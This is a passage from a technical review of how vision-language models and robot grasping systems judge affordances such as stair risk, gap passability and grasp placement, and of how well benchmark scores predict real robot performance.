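A single staircase is a simpler test because the model doesn't have to remember a building. Miki, Schmid and colleagues (2026) ran such a test as a side experiment in *Bridging vision-language reasoning and learned control for legged navigation in the wild*, their paper on a hiking robot. They showed three generations of Google's Gemini 27 photographs of staircases with risers between 13 and 18 cm high and asked how risky the stairs were for a four-legged robot. One version of the prompt set no height limit. Two others added that stairs had to be lower than 10 cm or lower than 15 cm to be safe. The photographs were the same for every prompt, so only the robot's stated ability changed.

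Dividing the riser height by the limit gives a ratio whose critical value is 1 by definition. With a 15 cm limit, a 13 cm riser has a ratio of 0.87 and a 15.5 cm riser has a ratio of 1.03. An ideal judge answers "yes" for every riser below 15 cm and "no" for every riser above it. When the limit drops to 10 cm, the change from "yes" to "no" also moves to 10 cm, and the judge answers "no" for all the stairs.

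Real judges also misjudge heights. When Miki and colleagues simply asked for the height of the risers, Gemini 3.0 and 3.5 were wrong by about 0.7 cm on average. The fourth column of the table shows how often a judge with errors of this size would say yes if it applied the 15 cm rule perfectly. (The calculation assumes that the errors follow a normal curve centred on the true height, which gives them a standard deviation of about 0.9 cm.)

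| Riser | Ratio, 15 cm limit | Ideal answer, 15 cm limit | "Yes" answers with height errors | Ratio, 10 cm limit | Ideal answer, 10 cm limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13.0 cm | 0.87 | Yes | 99% | 1.30 | No |
| 14.5 cm | 0.97 | Yes | 72% | 1.45 | No |
| 15.5 cm | 1.03 | No | 28% | 1.55 | No |
| 16.0 cm | 1.07 | No | 13% | 1.60 | No |
| 17.0 cm | 1.13 | No | 1% | 1.70 | No |
| 18.0 cm | 1.20 | No | under 0.1% | 1.80 | No |

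Under the 10 cm limit, Gemini 3.0 and 3.5 gave every staircase the highest risk. A model that refused all stairs would do equally well, but these two had called the same stairs low-risk when the prompt set no limit, so the limit did change their answers. Under the 15 cm limit, they refused all stairs with risers of 17 cm or more but repeatedly accepted risers of 15.5 and 16 cm. The table shows that measurement errors could produce many of these mistakes, so they don't necessarily mean the models misunderstood the rule.

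Gemini 2.5's height estimates were wrong by about 1.8 cm on average, and when the limit was 15 cm, it accepted every staircase. If it had applied the limit to estimates with errors of that size, it would have accepted an 18 cm riser only about one time in ten. It must therefore have failed to apply the limit as well as misjudged the heights.

Two further findings make it harder to treat measuring and deciding as separate steps. The models' estimates for a single staircase changed with the viewpoint and the width of the camera's view. According to Miki and colleagues, estimates also tended to drift towards whatever limit the prompt mentioned, which would mean that telling a model about the robot changes its estimate of the stairs.

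The task gives the robot's climbing limit as a number, so a model can solve it by estimating the riser height and comparing the two. A climber doesn't need to know the height in centimetres. The correct answers are also based on that limit rather than on a robot's attempts on these stairs, so the test doesn't show whether the models know what a four-legged robot can climb.

In a separate test from the same research, changing the body made very little difference. Gemini 3.5 rated the risk of different kinds of ground and obstacles, and the researchers compared the resulting maps with maps of the truly risky areas. Replacing the description of the four-legged robot with one of an unspecified robot lowered the overlap only from 0.83 to 0.82 in simulated scenes, and from 0.90 to 0.88 in photographs containing signs. Walls and deep water are bad for almost any ground robot, so a model can score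 well on scenes like these without taking the body into account. Photographs for this kind of test should therefore include places that suit some bodies and not others.

### Different widths on the same route

A change of body should affect how a model moves as well as how it answers. Zou, Shi and colleagues (2026) tested this in *PASS-VLN*, using simulated buildings and short commands such as "move forward and stop between the sofa and the table". They kept the scene, command, starting position and intended route the same, and set the robot's width to 0.20, 0.35, 0.50 or 0.70 m. The robot should reach the target if the route is wide enough, and otherwise stop shortly before the first gap that is too narrow.

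The model is a VLA that also uses a depth camera, which measures the distance to surfaces. The system uses these distances to draw a map of the nearby floor from above, then thickens every obstacle sideways by half the robot's width plus a safety margin. Without the margin, the system adds 10 cm to each side of a 60 cm gap for a robot 20 cm wide, leaving 40 cm open. For a robot 70 cm wide, it adds 35 cm to each side and the gap closes. The learned part of the system receives this thickened map, along with the camera images and the command.

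Zou and colleagues tested 2,451 routes that a robot 0.20 m wide could pass but one 0.70 m wide could not. They counted a pair of runs as correct only if the narrow robot reached the target and the wide one stopped in time, which happened in 75.0% of cases. They had trained the model only with widths of 0.35 and 0.70 m, but it also got 69.8% of the pairs right for 0.20 and 0.50 m. A robot that ignored its width would do the same thing both times and normally fail one half of each pair. It could pass both halves if the gap was so close to the target that the same stopping place counted for both, which can happen because the scoring accepts any stop within 1.5 m.

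Zou and colleagues also built a version that received the ordinary map, without thickened obstacles, and the robot's width as text in the prompt. It did nearly as well with the two widths used in training, getting 73.4% of the pairs right. With new widths of 0.20 and 0.50 m, it got only 11.7% right, mostly because the narrow robot stopped at gaps it could have passed. Two training widths may have been too few, since a model trained only on "0.35" and "0.70" can treat them as names for two robots without learning that 0.20 is smaller than either. A failure with numbers in text may therefore be due more to how the model handles the numbers than to its grasp of space.

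The thickened map works much better, but the success is less surprising because ordinary geometry does the comparison between gap and body before the neural network is involved. The network still has to connect the map with the command and steer accordingly, but the result doesn't show that it can judge a gap by looking. The system also depends on someone entering the right width, whereas the people on Mark's blocks needed no such figure. Zou and colleagues suggest that the setting could be updated when a robot carries a wide load.

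The study's most important comparison is with a robot that had perfect information about whether it could pass. The researchers trained a second model as though the robot were only 0.10 m wide, so nearly every route was open and the model never learned to allow for the robot's body. During the test, the simulator checked the remaining route against the robot's real width and forced the robot to stop whenever the route was blocked. The figures below are for commands that spelled out the route.

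| Robot width | Measure | PASS-VLN | Perfect yes-or-no signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 m | Success | 83.3% | 83.6% |
| 0.20 m | Success without a collision | 81.1% | 80.0% |
| 0.70 m | Success | 81.4% | 84.4% |
| 0.70 m | Success without a collision | 69.2% | 42.5% |

With a narrow robot, the two did about equally well. With a wide one, the perfect signal led to slightly more successes, but about half of those successes involved hitting something. Some routes are passable only if the robot lines itself up with the opening and keeps to the middle, and a "yes" doesn't include those instructions. The camera can add to the problem. *Embodied Agents Take Control* (2026) notes that in doorway trials with a real robot, the camera can get through an opening before the body does, so the view ahead may look clear while the robot's sides are still between the door posts.

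The comparison is somewhat unfair to the yes-or-no signal, because Zou and colleagues paired it with a driver that had only practised with a very thin body. A conventional steering program that knew the robot's true width might avoid most of the collisions. Still, the result shows that a correct answer about passability is not enough to guide a body through a gap. Even a VLM that answered every question about doorways correctly would need another part of the system to steer the robot through them.

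Zou and colleagues then tried their system on a real robot 43 cm wide, with three attempts at each passage width. It drove through passages of 60 cm and more without touching the sides, got through a 50 cm passage in two of three attempts with slight contact, and always stopped at the 40 cm passage. Because only the passage width changed, a fixed rule about centimetres could have produced the same behaviour. The evidence that the system adapts to its body comes from the pairs in simulation.

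### Separating measuring, arithmetic and perceiving

A better test would present the same doorways and robots in several ways. Suppose a tester has two robots, 45 and 65 cm wide, and drives each many times through an adjustable opening to establish the correct answers. The tester then asks a model whether each robot could drive straight through a given opening without touching the sides.

| Information about the opening | Information about the robot | What the model has to do |
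|---|---|---|
| Width in centimetres | Width in centimetres | Compare two numbers |
| Photograph | Width in centimetres | Measure the opening, then compare |
| Width in centimetres | Video of the robot | Measure the robot, then compare |
| Photograph | Video of the robot | Judge the fit without any figures |

The video would show the robot moving among furniture and through other openings, but never at the opening being judged. A model that succeeds with two numbers but fails with a photograph and a number has trouble measuring, as the newer Gemini models apparently did with stairs. If a model judged the fit well from the photograph and the video but estimated both widths poorly in centimetres, that would be the best sign that it relates the opening to the body directly, as Mark's participants seem to have done with seats.

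The tester can then compare the model's threshold for each robot with the real one. Suppose the robots' attempts give thresholds of 49 and 70 cm, which are 21 cm apart. If the model's thresholds are 55 and 65 cm, they differ in the right direction but by only 10 cm, about half the real difference.

The test also needs changes that should not move the thresholds, such as repainting the robot or rewording the question. Both robots should have the same name, because a word like "humanoid" suggests a human's width even when the robot is 90 cm across. For a VLA, the tester can bolt lightweight panels to the robot's sides without changing any settings, let it move around for a while, and see whether it starts to avoid gaps it used to go through.

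People as well as models should take every version of the test, with both a still photograph and a short film of someone approaching the opening. If people misjudge the fit from the photograph but not from the film, a model's failure with the photograph is weak evidence about what it could perceive.

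## Pointing to the right place and grasping

A yes or no is enough to answer a question about a doorway, but to pick up a mug, a robot also needs to know where to put its fingers, how to turn its gripper and how far to open it. Some tests have a model mark the right place in an image, while others have a robot attempt the grasp.

### Maps of where an action is possible

PAC Bench accepts the name of an action as an answer, but an affordance map has to show where in the image someone could perform that action. In a picture of a knife, the map for grasping covers the handle and the map for cutting covers the blade.

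The UMD dataset (2015) labels the parts of 17 kinds of object with seven affordances. AGD20K covers 50 kinds of object and 36 affordances. According to *Token-Based Affordance Grounding with Large Vision-Language Models* (2026), AGD20K contains 20,061 photographs of people using objects and 3,755 taken from the user's viewpoint. One of its test settings uses kinds of object the model wasn't trained on. For example, a model trained on where to hold a badminton racket has to mark where to hold an axe.

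Researchers compare a model's map with the labelled one in several ways.

- Intersection over union (IoU) is the area that the two regions share, divided by the area they cover together. If each covers 20 cm² and they share 10 cm², the IoU is 10/30 = 0.33.
- Similarity (SIM) is for graded maps, which give each pixel a weight. The program scales both maps so that their weights add up to 1, takes the smaller weight at each pixel and adds these up. Identical maps score 1.
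- Kullback-Leibler divergence (KLD) adds up p × ln(p/q) over all pixels, where p is the labelled weight and q the predicted one. Identical maps score 0, and higher scores are worse.
- Normalised scanpath saliency (NSS) measures how far the predicted weights in the labelled places exceed the map's average, in standard deviations.

Suppose a label divides its weight equally between two squares on the handle of a mug. A blurred prediction puts 0.4 on each of these and 0.1 on each of two squares on the body. Its SIM is 0.8 and its KLD is 0.22. Another prediction puts all its weight on one of the handle squares. Its SIM is 0.5, and its KLD is infinite because it puts no weight on the other handle square. In practice, programs add a tiny constant, so the result is very large instead of infinite. The second prediction would still be better for a robot, because it never sends the robot to the wrong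 part of the mug.

In *Affordance-R1*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained an open VLM, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, to find such regions by reinforcement learning. The model gave eight answers to each question, and training made the better ones more likely. Answers earned points for boxes that overlapped the labelled ones by more than half, for the right number of boxes, for naming the right affordance, and for including a step that checked the reasoning. A separate program then turned the boxes into exact outlines. The training questions, called ReasonAff, often imply a task. For example, one asks where to put your thumb and forefinger to pour wine into a glass.

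The table shows average IoU as a percentage. The model had trained on questions like those in ReasonAff, but not on the other two datasets.

| Test | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Best other model | Affordance-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReasonAff | 25.2 | 63.0 | 67.4 |
| UMD | 33.2 | 44.3 | 49.9 |
| AGD20K | 20.3 | 27.0 | 31.8 |

Affordance-R1 led on all three datasets, but its advantage over the original Qwen model was 42 points on ReasonAff and only 17 on UMD and 12 on AGD20K. Much of what it learned was therefore specific to the kind of question or label in its training data. On AGD20K it had the best IoU, SIM and NSS, but three of the six other models had a better (lower) KLD. All seven had a KLD of about 9 or more, probably because they produce sharp outlines, which raise KLD.

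New actions are harder for models than new objects. *Zero-shot 2D Grounding with Novel Affordance Types* (Zhang and Yeh, 2026) split UMD and AGD20K so that no action in the test set appeared in training. OOAL, an earlier specialised model, had an IoU of 18.3% on UMD and 10.6% on AGD20K, while Zhang and Yeh's method reached 30.3% and 22.9%. They also found that GPT-5.2 could not reliably draw a box around the right region, but they give only examples and no score.

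The method finds the objects that best match the action word, divides them into patches and gives more weight to patches that match the word. It doesn't represent a hand, and neither do the labels, since each picture has one correct map per action, whoever is acting. A high score shows that a model connects actions with parts of objects, but not that it takes a particular body into account.

### Pointing with coordinates

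Many VLMs that cannot draw a map can still point to a spot by writing its coordinates. *Dissecting Embodied Abilities in Multimodal Language Models through Skill-level Evaluation and Diagnosis* (2025) describes a format in which (0, 0) is the top left corner of the image and (1, 1) is the bottom right. *PointRL* (2026) notes that a point can serve as a target for a robot's hand.

Clark, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *MolmoPoint*, argue that writing coordinates forces a model to learn a complicated system of numbers. Their model instead selects a region of the image, then a patch within it, then a spot within the patch. It scored 70.7% on PointBench, a set of pointing questions. *Efficient Visual Pointing for Embodied AI* (2026) reports 72.7% on PointArena 2026 for a model that writes coordinates, before any extra training. Both scores average several kinds of question, including counting,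 spatial relations and affordances, so they don't measure how often the models found the right place for an action.

A robot's camera moves, so the robot also has to find the same spot again from a new angle. *Towards Cross-View Point Correspondence in Vision-Language Models* (2025) introduced 1,000 questions that test this, focusing on things a person would operate, such as light switches and teacup handles. In some questions, the model sees a point marked in one photograph and has to mark the same point in another.

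Pointing tests can also prevent a model from answering that an action is impossible. One of the prompts in *Point-It-Out* (2025) states that the object in the question always exists and forbids the reply "I don't know". This makes answers easier to score, but a model is not penalized for pointing at something every time.

A grasp requires more than a correct point. A two-fingered gripper needs three numbers for its position, three for its orientation and one for its opening. *Deep Learning for Detecting Robotic Grasps* (2013) reported how often the centre of a predicted grasp was close to the centre of a labelled one, but warned that this measure might overestimate performance because it ignores the gripper's orientation.

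### A grasp that passes the test and fails

When a camera points straight down at an object, a rectangle can describe the grasp. Its centre and angle give the gripper's position and rotation, two opposite sides represent the fingers, and the distance between those sides is the opening. In the Cornell dataset, people drew 8,019 such rectangles on 885 images of 240 objects. A predicted grasp counts as correct if its angle is within 30° of a labelled rectangle's and its IoU with that rectangle is above 0.25. The IoU threshold is low because one label can stand for many good grasps, for example when a rectangle covers the whole length of a pen.

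Suppose a smooth plastic block 5 cm wide lies on a table. The labelled rectangle measures 10 by 2 cm and crosses the block at a right angle. A program predicts a rectangle with the same size and centre, turned by 25°.

1. The angle is within the 30° limit.
2. The two rectangles share a diamond of 2²/sin 25° = 9.5 cm² and together cover 20 + 20 − 9.5 = 30.5 cm². The IoU is 0.31, so the grasp passes.
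3. The robot has small, rounded fingertips, which now press on the block 25° away from square. They can hold it without sliding only if the coefficient of friction is at least tan 25° = 0.47. (This coefficient is the largest sideways force a contact can resist, divided by the force pressing the surfaces together.)
4. If the coefficient is only 0.3, the fingertips slide along the block and the robot drops it.

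Rubber fingertips with a coefficient of 0.8 could hold the block with the same grasp, but the rectangle score would not change.

*Jacquard* (Depierre, Dellandréa and Chen, 2018) reports similar failures in practice. In most of the failures of its best network, the rectangle looked right and the robot lifted the object but dropped it while moving it. The measure also wrongly rejects good grasps in places that nobody labelled.

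*GraspNet* (Fang, Wang and colleagues, 2019) scores predicted grasps by calculation instead of comparing them with labels, so it can score a grasp that nobody has labelled. It calculates how much friction each grasp needs for "force closure", meaning that the fingers can hold the object securely. With two fingers, force closure depends on whether the line between the contact points is close enough to perpendicular to both surfaces.

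The dataset grew into GraspNet-1Billion, which has over a billion grasps. *GraRe* (Yuan, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes its current scoring. The test takes a detector's 50 highest-ranked grasps in a scene and calculates the proportion that would hold among the top one, the top two, and so on up to all 50. It repeats this for six friction coefficients, evenly spaced from 0.2 to 1.2, and averages all the results to get the average precision (AP). The grasp in the example above needs a coefficient of 0.47, so it would count as wrong at 0.2 and 0.4 and as right at the other four values.

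Yuan and colleagues' best system had an AP of 60.0. It scored 77.7 in scenes with objects from the training data, but only 32.6 with unfamiliar ones. Unlike the rectangle measure, AP penalises grasps that need a lot of friction or would make the gripper hit something. But AP is of little use for measuring false affordances here, because Fang and colleagues chose many of the objects for being easy to grasp and did not test whether a detector can recognise an object that the gripper cannot pick up at all.

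Fang and colleagues checked the calculation with a real robot, using ten objects and 100 grasps per object at each of three required friction coefficients. Grasps that needed a coefficient of only 0.1 succeeded 96% of the time on average, those that needed 0.6 succeeded 63% of the time, and those that needed 1.0 succeeded 14% of the time. Printed markers on the objects gave their exact position, so this tested the calculation and not the robot's vision. *GraspIT* (2026) describes the match with real success as only moderate. The calculation separates good grasps from poor ones but is much less informative about those in between.

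### Do image scores predict real grasps?

Three studies scored systems on images and also tested the same systems on a real robot. *GQ-STN* by Gariépy, Ruel and colleagues (2019) compared a new grasp detector with an older one, MultiGrasp. Depierre and colleagues trained one network on Cornell and another on Jacquard, their own dataset of over a million simulated grasps. Yuan and colleagues tested three detectors on cluttered scenes.

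| Study | System | Image score | Real grasps that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depierre and colleagues | Network trained on Cornell | 86.9% (rectangle) | 60.5% |
| | Network trained on Jacquard | 81.9% (rectangle) | 78.4% |
| Gariépy and colleagues | MultiGrasp | 48.4% (rectangle) | 95.0% |
| | GQ-STN | 46.7% (rectangle) | 96.7% |
| Yuan and colleagues | GraspNet baseline | 35.9 (AP) | 73.4% |
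| | Scale-Balanced Grasp | 47.7 (AP) | 70.4% |
| | EconomicGrasp | 52.0 (AP) | 68.2% |

In every study, the system with the best image score had the lowest success rate on the robot, though for different reasons. Depierre and colleagues calculated both their image scores on Cornell images, which favoured the network trained on such images. The robot then had to pick up 28 everyday objects and industrial parts, and the network trained on a wider range of objects did better.

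The two success rates in Gariépy and colleagues' study differ by one grasp out of 60, so the detectors performed about equally well in the real trials. This is surprising, because a separate network trained to recognise secure grasps had classified 92.4% of GQ-STN's grasps on simulated images as secure, but only 30.6% of MultiGrasp's. The 12 household objects in the real trials may have been easy to lift even with a poor grasp.

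Yuan and colleagues' results depend on what counts as success. The detectors with higher AP had a lower success rate per attempt, but they completely cleared more of the ten scenes. The GraspNet baseline cleared one, Scale-Balanced Grasp three and EconomicGrasp seven. A detector that clears more scenes may also attempt more of the difficult objects, which would lower its success rate.

The same study has better evidence that AP measures something useful. Yuan and colleagues kept each detector's proposed grasps and improved only their order. AP rose for all three detectors, by 13.6, 5.1 and 4.1 points, and so did success on the real robot, by 15.5, 16.8 and 22.8 points. However, the detector with the smallest gain in AP had the largest gain on the robot. The robot carried out 37 grasps that had moved into the top three from tenth place or lower, and 35 of them succeeded. The detectors had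 evidently found good grasps but ranked worse ones above them.

*Benchmarking the Effects of Object Pose Estimation and Reconstruction on Robotic Grasping* (2026) suggests one reason image measures can mislead. When a program misjudged an object's position, the size of the error in three dimensions predicted whether a grasp would succeed much better than the size of the error in the flat image, which was a poor predictor. For example, a cup two centimetres further away looks almost the same in a photograph, but the gripper may close in front of it.

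Simulated trials include depth and contact, but they can still overestimate how often real grasps succeed. *A Benchmarking Study of Vision-based Robotic Grasping Algorithms* (Rameshbabu, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2025) tested four methods in 5,040 grasps. One neural network, GG-CNN, succeeded in 57% of its simulated grasps but only 27% of the real ones under matching conditions. Another method succeeded 85% of the time both in simulation and in reality.

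All these comparisons involve programs built for grasping. Wang and colleagues tested Affordance-R1 only on images, so its scores don't measure how often a robot following its maps would pick up an object.

### A good grasp for one gripper

For a gripper, the simplest body-scaled ratio is the object's width divided by the gripper's maximum opening. Jacquard's simulated grippers open to 10 cm, while Gariépy and colleagues used a real gripper that opened to 8.5 cm. A box 9 cm wide has a ratio of 0.90 for the simulated grippers and 1.06 for the real one, so a correct label in Jacquard can describe a grasp that is impossible for the real gripper.

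Grippers differ in more than how wide they open. Depierre and colleagues tried each successful grasp with fingers of five widths, from 1 to 6 cm, and recorded which widths worked. They also warn that people who label images may favour grasps that suit a human hand. For instance, a person can hook a finger through a mug's handle, but a gripper with two flat fingers cannot.

Rameshbabu and colleagues changed only the gripper on one of their robot arms. GG-CNN's success rate rose from 27% to 36% with a gripper whose fingers had a larger contact area, while the other three methods gained between about 0.5 and 3.5 percentage points. The larger contact area apparently let the gripper hold on even when the predicted grasp was slightly off.

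The rest of the robot matters too. *GraspBench* (Basit, Poudel and Shafique, 2026) tested six grasping programs on four simulated robots. Each program proposed grasps, a second program checked which ones the arm could reach, and the robot tried the highest-ranked reachable grasp. GraspGen, the most successful program, lifted the object in 85.2% of trials on one robot and 51.9% on another, although both had the same model of gripper. The gripper alone cannot explain this gap, but the cause is unclear because the robots had different arms, cameras and controllers. As in PASS-VLN, ordinary geometry rather than the learned part of the system took the robot's body into account.

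Developers can adapt a grasping method to a new hand by training it on new labels. The method in *T(R,O) Grasp++* (2026) was trained further on about six million simulated grasps for each of three hands, and then succeeded in 82.1%, 90.6% and 98.5% of real trials with them. This shows that the method can learn to use different hands, but not that it could judge what a new hand can hold just by seeing it. Mark's participants, by comparison, adjusted to their blocks after a little experience.

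### Choosing a grasp for the task

A grasp can be secure but wrong for the task. Basit and colleagues saw some successful grasps lift a glass by its rim, which may not suit pouring or drinking. Roboticists call choosing a grasp to suit the task "task-oriented grasping". For example, a robot has to hold a knife by the handle to cut with it, but to hand it over safely, the robot should hold the flat of the blade and leave the handle free for the other person. The right grasp therefore depends on the request, even when the knife and gripper are the same.

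A language model can help here. In one common arrangement, a grasp detector proposes many grasps, a vision-language component scores how relevant each part of the scene is to the request, and the robot chooses a grasp that scores well with both components. *VLAff* (2026) does both jobs in one model, with separate outputs for the affordance map and the grasp. It adds a second image-processing component because VLMs are often weak at tasks that need precise location.

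*VCoT-Grasp* (2025) tested a model that grasps objects named in an instruction. After further training on about 450 photographs of some objects, the model succeeded more often than two earlier methods on a real robot, both with those objects and with new ones. But a trial counted as a success if the arm lifted the right object stably and without a noticeable collision, so a robot that had to cut with a knife could have picked it up by the blade and still passed. The result supports using language to choose an object, but not yet to choose the part that suits a task. Affordance-R1's performance on ReasonAff is better evidence for choosing the part, but that test involved no grasping.

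A test of task-oriented grasping should vary both the request and the gripper. For example, the tester could ask where a robot should hold a bread knife with a thin blade and a handle 3 cm thick.

| Request | Gripper that opens to 8 cm | Gripper that opens to 2 cm |
|---|---|---|
| Cut the bread | The handle | Nowhere: the handle is too thick |
| Hand me the knife | The flat of the blade | The flat of the blade |

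A model that ignores the request can get at most two of the four answers right, and one that ignores the gripper can get at most three. The tester has to allow "nowhere" as an answer, and should confirm the other three answers by having the robots pick up the knife and do the task.

### What a successful grasp shows

Robots can grasp well without any language. Two methods that Rameshbabu and colleagues tested, from 2008 and 2011, also use no learning. One traces the outline of an object's top surface and looks for two opposite points where the fingers would balance. The other searches the depth image for shapes that fit between the fingers. With some modern improvements, these two methods succeeded in 77 to 97% of real grasps, depending on the conditions, while the two neural networks succeeded in 25 to 75%. The networks had not trained on these conditions, and one of them did much worse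 on a patterned background, so the comparison doesn't show that learning is useless for grasping.

Newer networks do better. The network in *A Cross-view Fusion Framework for Robust 6-DoF Grasp Pose Estimation* (2026) succeeded in 96% of its attempts on piles of unfamiliar objects, compared with 77% for the GraspNet baseline. *MMGNet* (2026) reports success rates of 84% for household objects and 81% for a harder set. The robot in these trials took whichever object offered the best grasp, so the task didn't require identifying objects or their uses.

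Some of what makes a grasp possible isn't visible in an image. In *GraspTune* (2026), a robot using GraspNet held on to the object in 71.0% of 600 trials. Letting it also adjust its grip using touch sensors in its fingertips raised this to 84.3%. Rameshbabu and colleagues found that heavy or slippery objects, such as a mustard bottle and a pear, could slip even from grasps that looked good. A model given only a photograph may be unable to tell how heavy or slippery such objects are.

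A high success rate is therefore good evidence that a system relates the shapes of objects to its own gripper, at least for lifting. It doesn't show that the system could choose a suitable part for a task or judge what another gripper could hold. A VLM, by contrast, may be able to name a knife's handle as the part to hold, and perhaps point to it, but not supply the angle, opening and force needed to keep the knife in the gripper. The patients D.F. and R.V. showed a similar split between grasping shapes and recognising them.

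When a robot has to choose the right part of an object and grasp it, separate scores for the two tasks may not show how often it does both. If it chooses the right part in 80% of trials and holds the object securely in 80%, it could do both in 60% to 80% of trials, depending on how often the two kinds of mistake occur together. The tester needs to record both results for every trial and count how often the robot held the right part securely.

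## What models represent but do not say

The patient D.F. could not report the angle of a slot, but she turned her hand correctly to post a card through it, so her brain held information about the angle that was missing from her reports. A VLM might similarly represent that a gap is too narrow for a robot and still answer that the robot will fit. Researchers cannot detect this from the model's answers alone, even when they replace a photograph with a written description, so they have to examine its internal activity.

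When a VLM receives a photograph, its vision encoder divides the image into small patches and turns each patch into a list of numbers. Later layers calculate new lists from these. A linear probe is a simple classifier that researchers train on the numbers from one layer while leaving the model unchanged. To test whether a layer distinguishes wide doorways from narrow ones, they could run several hundred labelled photographs through the model and fit one weight to each number. The probe multiplies each number by its weight, adds up the results and classifies the doorway as wide if the total exceeds a cut-off. For a quantity such as an angle, the total is the estimate. Researchers then report R², which is 1 if the estimates are perfect and 0 if they are no better than always guessing the average.

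If the probe succeeds on new photographs, the layer must contain the information in a form that a weighted sum can extract. But the weights belong to the probe, and the model may never calculate that sum or anything like it.

### Walkable paths in a network that only names rooms

*Computational mechanisms underlying cortical responses to the affordance properties of visual scenes* (Bonner and Epstein, 2018) gives an example of information that a network represents but does not need for its task. Bonner and Epstein ran 50 photographs of indoor scenes through a neural network trained only to name the type of scene, such as a kitchen. People had drawn the paths they would take through each scene, starting from the bottom of the picture, and the researchers turned these drawings into a profile of walkable directions for each photograph.

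The researchers used representational similarity analysis to compare the path profiles with the network's activity. For each of the 1,225 possible pairs of the fifty photographs, they calculated how much the two path profiles differed and how much the network's activity differed, then correlated the two sets of differences. The correlation is positive if rooms with similar paths tend to produce similar activity. It rose through the network's early layers, peaked in the fifth of eight, and fell in the last three, which are closest to the network's only output, a scene name such as "kitchen".

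Bonner and Epstein had used the same photographs in a brain-scanning study in 2017. Participants only had to press a button when they saw a bathroom, but activity in the occipital place area, a region that responds strongly to scenes, reflected the walkable paths. The network's fifth layer accounted for over half of the match between this activity and the paths. In *Early spatiotemporal dynamics of navigational affordance coding in the dorsal visual cortex* (2026), Zamboni, Lowndes and colleagues repeated the experiment with 14 people. They found the match in the occipital place area again, but it was strongest in earlier visual areas that represent the lower half of the view, where the floor usually is. They caution that the 50 photographs all show very similar indoor scenes.

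*Humans and CNNs see differently* (Bartnik and Groen, 2023) used more varied scenes and asked how a person could move through them. In the study, 152 people labelled 231 indoor and outdoor photographs. The possible actions included walking, cycling, driving, swimming, boating and climbing. Judgements about these actions had an average correlation of 0.30 with judgements about objects, materials and other scene properties, which had an average correlation of 0.61 with one another. So the actions people thought possible did not simply follow from the other properties they saw in a scene.

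Twelve people then viewed 90 of the photographs in a scanner. Activity in all three scene-selective regions matched the action judgements better than it matched any other property. Networks trained to classify scenes matched the action judgements worse than they matched any other property. Bartnik and Groen note that an earlier study found no strong sign of affordances in these regions, possibly because it covered a different range of actions.

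The group later scanned 20 people. Bartnik, Vukšić and colleagues (2024), in *Unveiling task-dependent action affordance representations*, report that CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions, predicted the action judgements and the brain activity better than the classifiers did. The journal article, *Representation of locomotive action affordances in human behavior* (2025), adds that training networks directly on affordance labels made them match people more closely, but that no network fully captured people's judgements. The 2024 abstract suggests that the brain activity depends on the viewer's task, but the 2025 article concludes that it doesn't.

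Networks trained to name scenes therefore seem to pick up where a path leads through an ordinary room more readily than whether a place allows climbing or swimming. None of these studies varied the body of the person acting. Their labels record what people thought possible or which route they would choose, so the studies cannot show whether a network registers what a wheelchair user could do.

### What the encoder supports and what the model answers

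Judging whether two circles overlap is a little like judging whether a doorway is wide enough to walk through, since both depend on the size of a gap. *Vision language models are blind* (2024) found that VLMs judged overlap almost perfectly when the circles were far apart but made mistakes when they were close. Linear probes on the encoders of two open models showed that the encoders had captured the information needed for the right answer.

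*Hidden in plain sight* (Fu, Bonnen et al., 2025) makes a similar comparison for affordances. Its test shows one picture with a dot on part of an object, such as a handle, and a second picture with four dots labelled A to D. The task is to choose the dot on the part with the same function, which may belong to a different kind of object. To test an encoder alone, the researchers chose the dot whose patch had features most similar to those of the patch under the first dot. This required no training. They then gave the same task to a VLM built on that encoder, once with the pictures and once with a blank image.

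| Encoder | Encoder alone | VLM | VLM with a blank image |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | 41.1% | 15.5% | 15.4% |
| ImageNet classifier | 38.0% | 17.8% | 16.8% |
| CLIP | 29.5% | 17.1% | 14.9% |
| SigLIP | 24.8% | 14.7% | 16.0% |

Random guessing would score about 25%. The VLMs scored lower than that, and about the same without the pictures. They seem to have chosen certain answer letters more often regardless of the image, which would put them below chance if those letters were seldom correct.

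The DINOv2 encoder clearly supports better answers than its VLM gave. But CLIP was only slightly above chance and SigLIP was at chance, and most VLMs use encoders of these kinds. This test therefore gives little evidence that these encoders contain information about what parts are for that is missing from their VLMs' answers.

The comparison also favours the encoder. The researchers' program had the dots' locations and only had to compare patches, while the VLM had to find the dots, read their labels and work out what to compare. Some of its failure may come from those steps. When Fu and colleagues trained different parts of the VLM on 5,000 examples of each task, training the language model helped most and made the VLM attend more to the dots and their labels. They conclude that the language model is the bottleneck. The result is consistent with that conclusion, but it doesn't distinguish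 a failure to find the dots from a failure to use the encoder's information about handles.

Takishita, Gala and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Can Compensate for Deficiencies in Visual Representations*, limited how far the encoders of three VLMs could combine information from different parts of an image. The language model largely made up for the loss, so it isn't always the weak part. How well a model uses visual information may depend on how easily that information can be put into words. *VLMs Need Words* (2026) reports that VLMs compare named things much better than unnamed ones, even if probes find enough information about both. Teaching a model made-up names for unfamiliar shapes closed much of the gap. This could be a particular problem for affordances, since English has no word for, say, an opening just too narrow for a robot 65 cm wide.

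### Slant

Whether a person can stand on a surface depends partly on its slope. If the coefficient of friction between shoe and ground is 0.5, a person begins to slide at about 27°. A model would reject a gentle ramp if it judged every slope to be 45°, and would approve a steep roof if it judged them all to be 0°.

In *Anchored, Not Graded* (June 2026), Zhang, Golovanevsky and colleagues tested how well VLMs judge slant from texture alone. Each image showed two flat, polka-dotted surfaces that met in a ridge or a valley. The only clue to the slant was how the dots changed in size and shape. People underestimate slant in such images, judging it to be about 0.56 of its true value on average. They would therefore judge slants of 30° and 60° to be about 17° and 34°, but would still see the 60° surface as steeper.

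The models' answers did not vary in this way. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite answered −45° for 301 of the 400 test images, and Qwen3.6-35B-A3B answered 0° for 274. All 12 recent models in the study, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7, repeated a few answers, which Zhang and colleagues call "anchoring", and distinguished ridges from valleys no better than chance. Rewording the question or supplying labelled examples did not help.

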